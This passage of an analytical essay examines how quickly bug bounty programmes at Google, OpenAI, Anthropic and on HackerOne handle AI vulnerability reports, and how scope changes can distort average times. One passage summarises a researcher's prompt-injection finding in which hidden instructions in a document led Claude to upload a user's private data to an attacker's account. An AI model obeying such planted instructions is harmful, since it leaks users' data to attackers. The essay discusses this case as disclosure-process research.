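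The review times for AI reports were also unusually similar. About 81% of reviews finished between one and three months after submission, and hardly any finished sooner. Review times normally vary much more because some cases are harder than others, as they did for the general reports. A disclosure deadline may have ended many of the AI reviews, in which case the 85.7-day figure partly reflects the deadline.

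Ayala and Garcia take the low fix rate as a sign that AI flaws are complex to patch, but inattentive maintainers seem at least as likely an explanation. The most common flaw in their data was path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. This is an ordinary bug that developers have known how to fix for decades. The data also provide little information about jailbreaks or prompt injections, the reports that companies find hardest to handle.

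Huntr's experience is weak evidence about what would happen if a company gave its AI reports to a separate team. The projects and rewards changed at the same time as huntr's scope, and huntr depends on each project's own maintainers.

### Google's counts and payments

Google has published more figures than most companies. It opened two specialised programmes, the Cloud VRP in October 2024 and the AI VRP a year later.

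| Programme or event | Reports | Known result | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports in the Abuse VRP, first year | Over 140 | About one in six led to mitigation | Over $50,000 |
| Tokyo AI event, April 2025 | Over 70 | Described as valid in press coverage | Over $400,000 |
| Cloud VRP, first months | Over 400 | Over 200 unique vulnerabilities | Over $500,000 |
| Cloud VRP, 2025 | 1,774 | 143 researchers rewarded | Over $3.5 million |
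| Open-source VRP, 2025 | 192 | 62 rewarded | Just under $330,000 |

The first row comes from Brown and Jaycox. The Tokyo figures are in Google's review of 2025, and the Cloud VRP's early figures are in Google's review of 2024. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* has the Cloud VRP's figures for its first full year, and heise online has the open-source figures.

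Google's AI VRP paid $390,000 between its launch in October 2025 and the end of the year, according to heise online. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports $350,000. Both give $890,000 as the total for AI flaws that year, including those reported before the launch. SecurityWeek attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI VRP, which can't be right if Google paid much of it in Tokyo six months before the launch.

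On either figure, the new programme paid more than six times as much in three months as Google had paid for AI reports in the first year. This doesn't show that staff worked faster. Google's early-2025 grid for abuse risks had a maximum of $13,337, whereas the AI VRP opened with a top base reward of $20,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google also held a live hacking event in Mexico City that October with AI among its targets, and some of the money may have been paid there. The Tokyo event paid about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year, but it was by invitation only.

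The share of useful reports doesn't measure handling speed either, and the shares in the table aren't comparable. Google recorded half of the Cloud VRP's early reports as unique vulnerabilities, while the AI figure counts only reports that led a product team to change something. A report can be recorded as a unique vulnerability without leading to a change.

To calculate the average handling time from the number of reports processed, an outsider would also need to know how many were open at once. In a steady queue, the average time to finish a report equals the number of open reports divided by the number finished per day. Google's Cloud VRP processed 1,774 reports in 2025, or about 4.9 a day. That published count is consistent with an average of about 10 days if 50 reports were usually open, or about 103 days if 500 were.

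### Promised and recorded times

OpenAI's stated targets don't show how quickly it handles reports. It aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its policy doesn't include data on how often it meets this target and doesn't cover model safety reports. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI promised a "prompt initial response" without specifying a time. It also set a goal of letting researchers publish within 90 days of OpenAI receiving a report, which is a target for the end of the process.

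HackerOne offers clients sample wording for a competitive programme that promises to triage critical reports within 24 hours and low-severity ones within 10 days. A company could adopt that wording on the day it opens an AI channel, before anyone has handled a report, so the promise is limited evidence of how quickly reports are handled. The same limitation applies to GitHub's promise of faster responses and to Piao and colleagues' finding that policies mentioning AI contain a longer list of response commitments.

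Fortune (2023) reported, shortly after OpenAI's general bounty opened, that staff were confirming or rejecting reports within two hours on average. By then they had accepted 14 vulnerabilities, and more than 500 people had signed up. This average would be a poor baseline for the Safety Bug Bounty, which opened nearly three years later. A new programme has no backlog, and staff can reject an out-of-scope jailbreak in minutes, which lowers an average that includes rejections.

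Coverage of the launch of OpenAI's safety programme gives counts and payments, not handling times. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. A few days later, Quinn counted 417, along with the safety programme's first two. Comparing the programmes' speeds would require OpenAI to release decision times for both over the same months.

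Recorded response times can be misleading. HackerOne excludes most automated replies from its time to first response, but it counts the opening message from its AI triage agent towards the response target. HackerOne notes that programmes often meet the target in minutes as a result. A company that turned on this agent in its channel for AI vulnerability reports could therefore report much faster responses, even if reporters waited just as long for a person to read their work.

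Researchers' own timelines include delays that such figures leave out. In October 2025, the researcher Rehberger found that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. SecurityWeek reports that he told Anthropic on 25 October, and that the company closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue. After he published his findings, Anthropic told him such flaws were in scope. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* dates the correction to 30 October.

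In a triage log, the initial closure could look like a very fast decision, but the right decision took five days and required a public post. Staff had used the boundary between safety and security to close a valid report, which shows how that boundary can delay handling.

Researchers have more reason to publish a timeline when something went wrong, as with the WhatsApp reports and Tenable's four-week search for the right address. They rarely write up a prompt injection that a company fixed in three days without dispute. Timelines from dedicated AI programmes are likely to be especially rare where participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, as Anthropic requires for its model safety bounty.

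### How an average can fall when nobody works faster

A new channel often comes with new scope rules, which can change the average decision time by themselves. Suppose a company receives 80 prompt injection reports a month, which take 3 days each to decide, and 20 jailbreak reports, which take 28 days each. The average is (80 × 3 + 20 × 28) / 100, or 8 days.

The company then opens a dedicated channel for AI reports and sends jailbreaks to a feedback form, where nobody measures how long they take to handle. The table uses invented numbers to show what the company could report, depending on what else happens.

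| Situation | Average | Median | 90% decided within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new channel | 8 days | 3 days | 28 days |
| Jailbreaks go elsewhere, injections take as long as before | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Jailbreaks go elsewhere, injections take longer | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Jailbreaks still arrive, but staff close them on the same day as out of scope | 2.4 days | 3 days | 3 days |

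In the second row, the average falls by more than 60% although staff handle no report faster. In the third, it falls even though every remaining report takes two days longer. The median, the time within which staff decide half of the reports, is a better guide here, but it can also mislead. If jailbreaks had been 60 of the 100 reports, removing them would have cut the median from 28 days to 3.

Google's figures could have a milder form of this problem. When Google launched its AI VRP, SecurityWeek reported that the program excluded jailbreaks. Google had already excluded them before the launch, but it now sends jailbreak reports to in-product feedback, so its triage staff probably see fewer of them.

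Something similar has happened across HackerOne without any change of scope. In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, Aggarwal and Singh analysed all reports on the platform for the year to March 2026. The average time to fix a flaw fell by about 80%, and the median fell by more than 70%. But the number of flaws that companies fixed each month also fell, by 46%, while submissions rose by 76%. Companies were therefore fixing about a third as many flaws per report submitted as before.

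Teams can measure time to fix only for flaws they have fixed. If they fix the easy ones and leave the rest, the average and median times fall while the backlog grows. Aggarwal and Singh found that the backlog of confirmed, unfixed flaws had grown 21-fold, and that the share of critical flaws that companies resolved had fallen from over 83% to under 40%. HackerOne's other figures show the backlog growing by only 131% over two years, so the company must be counting backlogs in two different ways. Either way, the falling fix times gave a badly incomplete picture because they excluded unfixed flaws.

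Public records don't show the same acceleration. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, among other records, and found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Their study concerns software flaws in general, but a company still can't safely assume that handling of its AI reports would have sped up or slowed down without a separate channel, because the trend depends on which records it uses.

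### What else changes when a channel opens

Higher rewards can shorten or lengthen handling times. They attract experienced researchers, whose clear reports take less time to check, but also people who send anything that might pay. If a company opens a separate channel and doubles its rewards in the same week, it can't separate the channel's effect on handling times from that of the rewards.

Report volume has also changed too much for a simple before-and-after comparison of handling times. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. If a company had opened an AI channel in January 2026, its handling times might have increased even if the channel helped, because waits rise steeply as staff approach full capacity.

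New staff can make a separate channel seem more effective than it is. If a company hires two specialists for its AI channel and waits fall, the same two people might have shortened waits just as much in a shared queue. New software raises the same problem. Elastic has built a triage agent that costs about $2 a report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. A team that installed one when it opened a new channel could easily attribute the software's effect to the channel.

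*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that those involving AI were becoming more complete and reliable, although a more complete report wasn't necessarily more valid. Staff may therefore need to ask fewer follow-up questions in 2026 than in 2024, whichever channel the reports come through.

### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would first match similar reports. Reviewers who don't know when a report arrived or how long it took to handle could sort reports by type of flaw, product, severity and how reliably the attack works. The study would then compare, for example, indirect injections into email assistants from the year before the launch with those from the year after. Reports that the new rules exclude would need a separate comparison, because removing them could otherwise look like faster handling.

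A study would also need a comparison programme that didn't change its intake. Suppose the median time to a triage decision falls from 12 days to 8 for AI reports after a separate channel opens, and from 10 days to 9 in the comparison programme. The second fall suggests that one day of the improvement would have happened anyway, leaving three days that the new channel might explain. This reasoning holds only if triage times in the two programmes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check that by comparing how the times changed in the months before the launch.

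Unchanged programmes are hard to find for comparison. Google froze most of its open-source programme in October 2026, and SecurityWeek reported changes to Google's Chrome and Android rewards earlier that year. The Cloud VRP may be the best comparison for the AI VRP, since it had been open for a year when the AI programme began. But it was still new, and it may share staff with the AI programme.

Shared staff could badly distort the result. If Google moved people from cloud reports to AI reports, cloud times might rise from 10 days to 12 while AI times fell from 12 to 8. The calculation would then show a six-day improvement from the new channel, although two of those days came from slower handling of cloud reports. The study should therefore also record handling times for all reports combined.

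Researchers should measure handling time from the first submission, even if staff later move the report. OpenAI may reroute reports between its safety and security programmes, and if each programme measures only its own handling time, a report that spends six days in one and two in the other could appear as a two-day case. Researchers would also have to track reports that remain in old queues. When Anthropic merged its unpaid disclosure programme into its bounty in May 2026, reports already in the old programme stayed there. A study of the new queue alone would miss them, and they may include some of the slowest cases.

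For each stage (first human response, triage decision and mitigation), the study should give the median and 90th percentile times. The 90th percentile matters because a channel could speed up routine injection reports while difficult abuse cases wait for months. The calculation must include reports that are still open. Survival analysis, a standard method, does this by treating a report that has been open for 90 days as one that takes more than 90 days. Both groups also need the same follow-up period, because a report from last month hasn't had time to become a slow one.

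If the study measured only speed, hasty rejections would count as fast handling, so it should also count closed reports that staff later reopened. Rehberger's report would be one of these, and its handling time would run until Anthropic accepted that it was in scope.

Google's first year of AI reports would have been too small a sample for much of this analysis. One in six of the 140 reports led to a mitigation, which gives about 23 cases, and the slowest tenth of those is two. The median handling time would also be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from the 7th fastest case to the 17th. Matching cases by type of flaw would divide them further.

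HackerOne and Bugcrowd are better placed to measure the effect of separate channels, because they hold timestamps from many companies and have AI categories on their submission forms. Aggarwal and Singh could evidently calculate fix times for the whole platform, so splitting them by AI category and type of channel seems feasible. Companies that chose separate channels would still differ from others in, for example, size and budget, but the platforms could compare each company's record before and after it opened a separate channel.

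A single company could measure the effect of specialist triage more reliably by assigning reports at random. For six months, it could receive all reports through one form and send half of the eligible AI reports to specialists and half to the general queue. Urgent reports would go straight to whoever could act fastest. Both halves would have the same rewards, scope and surges in volume, and the company would have to keep the total number of triage staff fixed. Because everyone would use the same form, the experiment wouldn't test whether a separate one confuses reporters.
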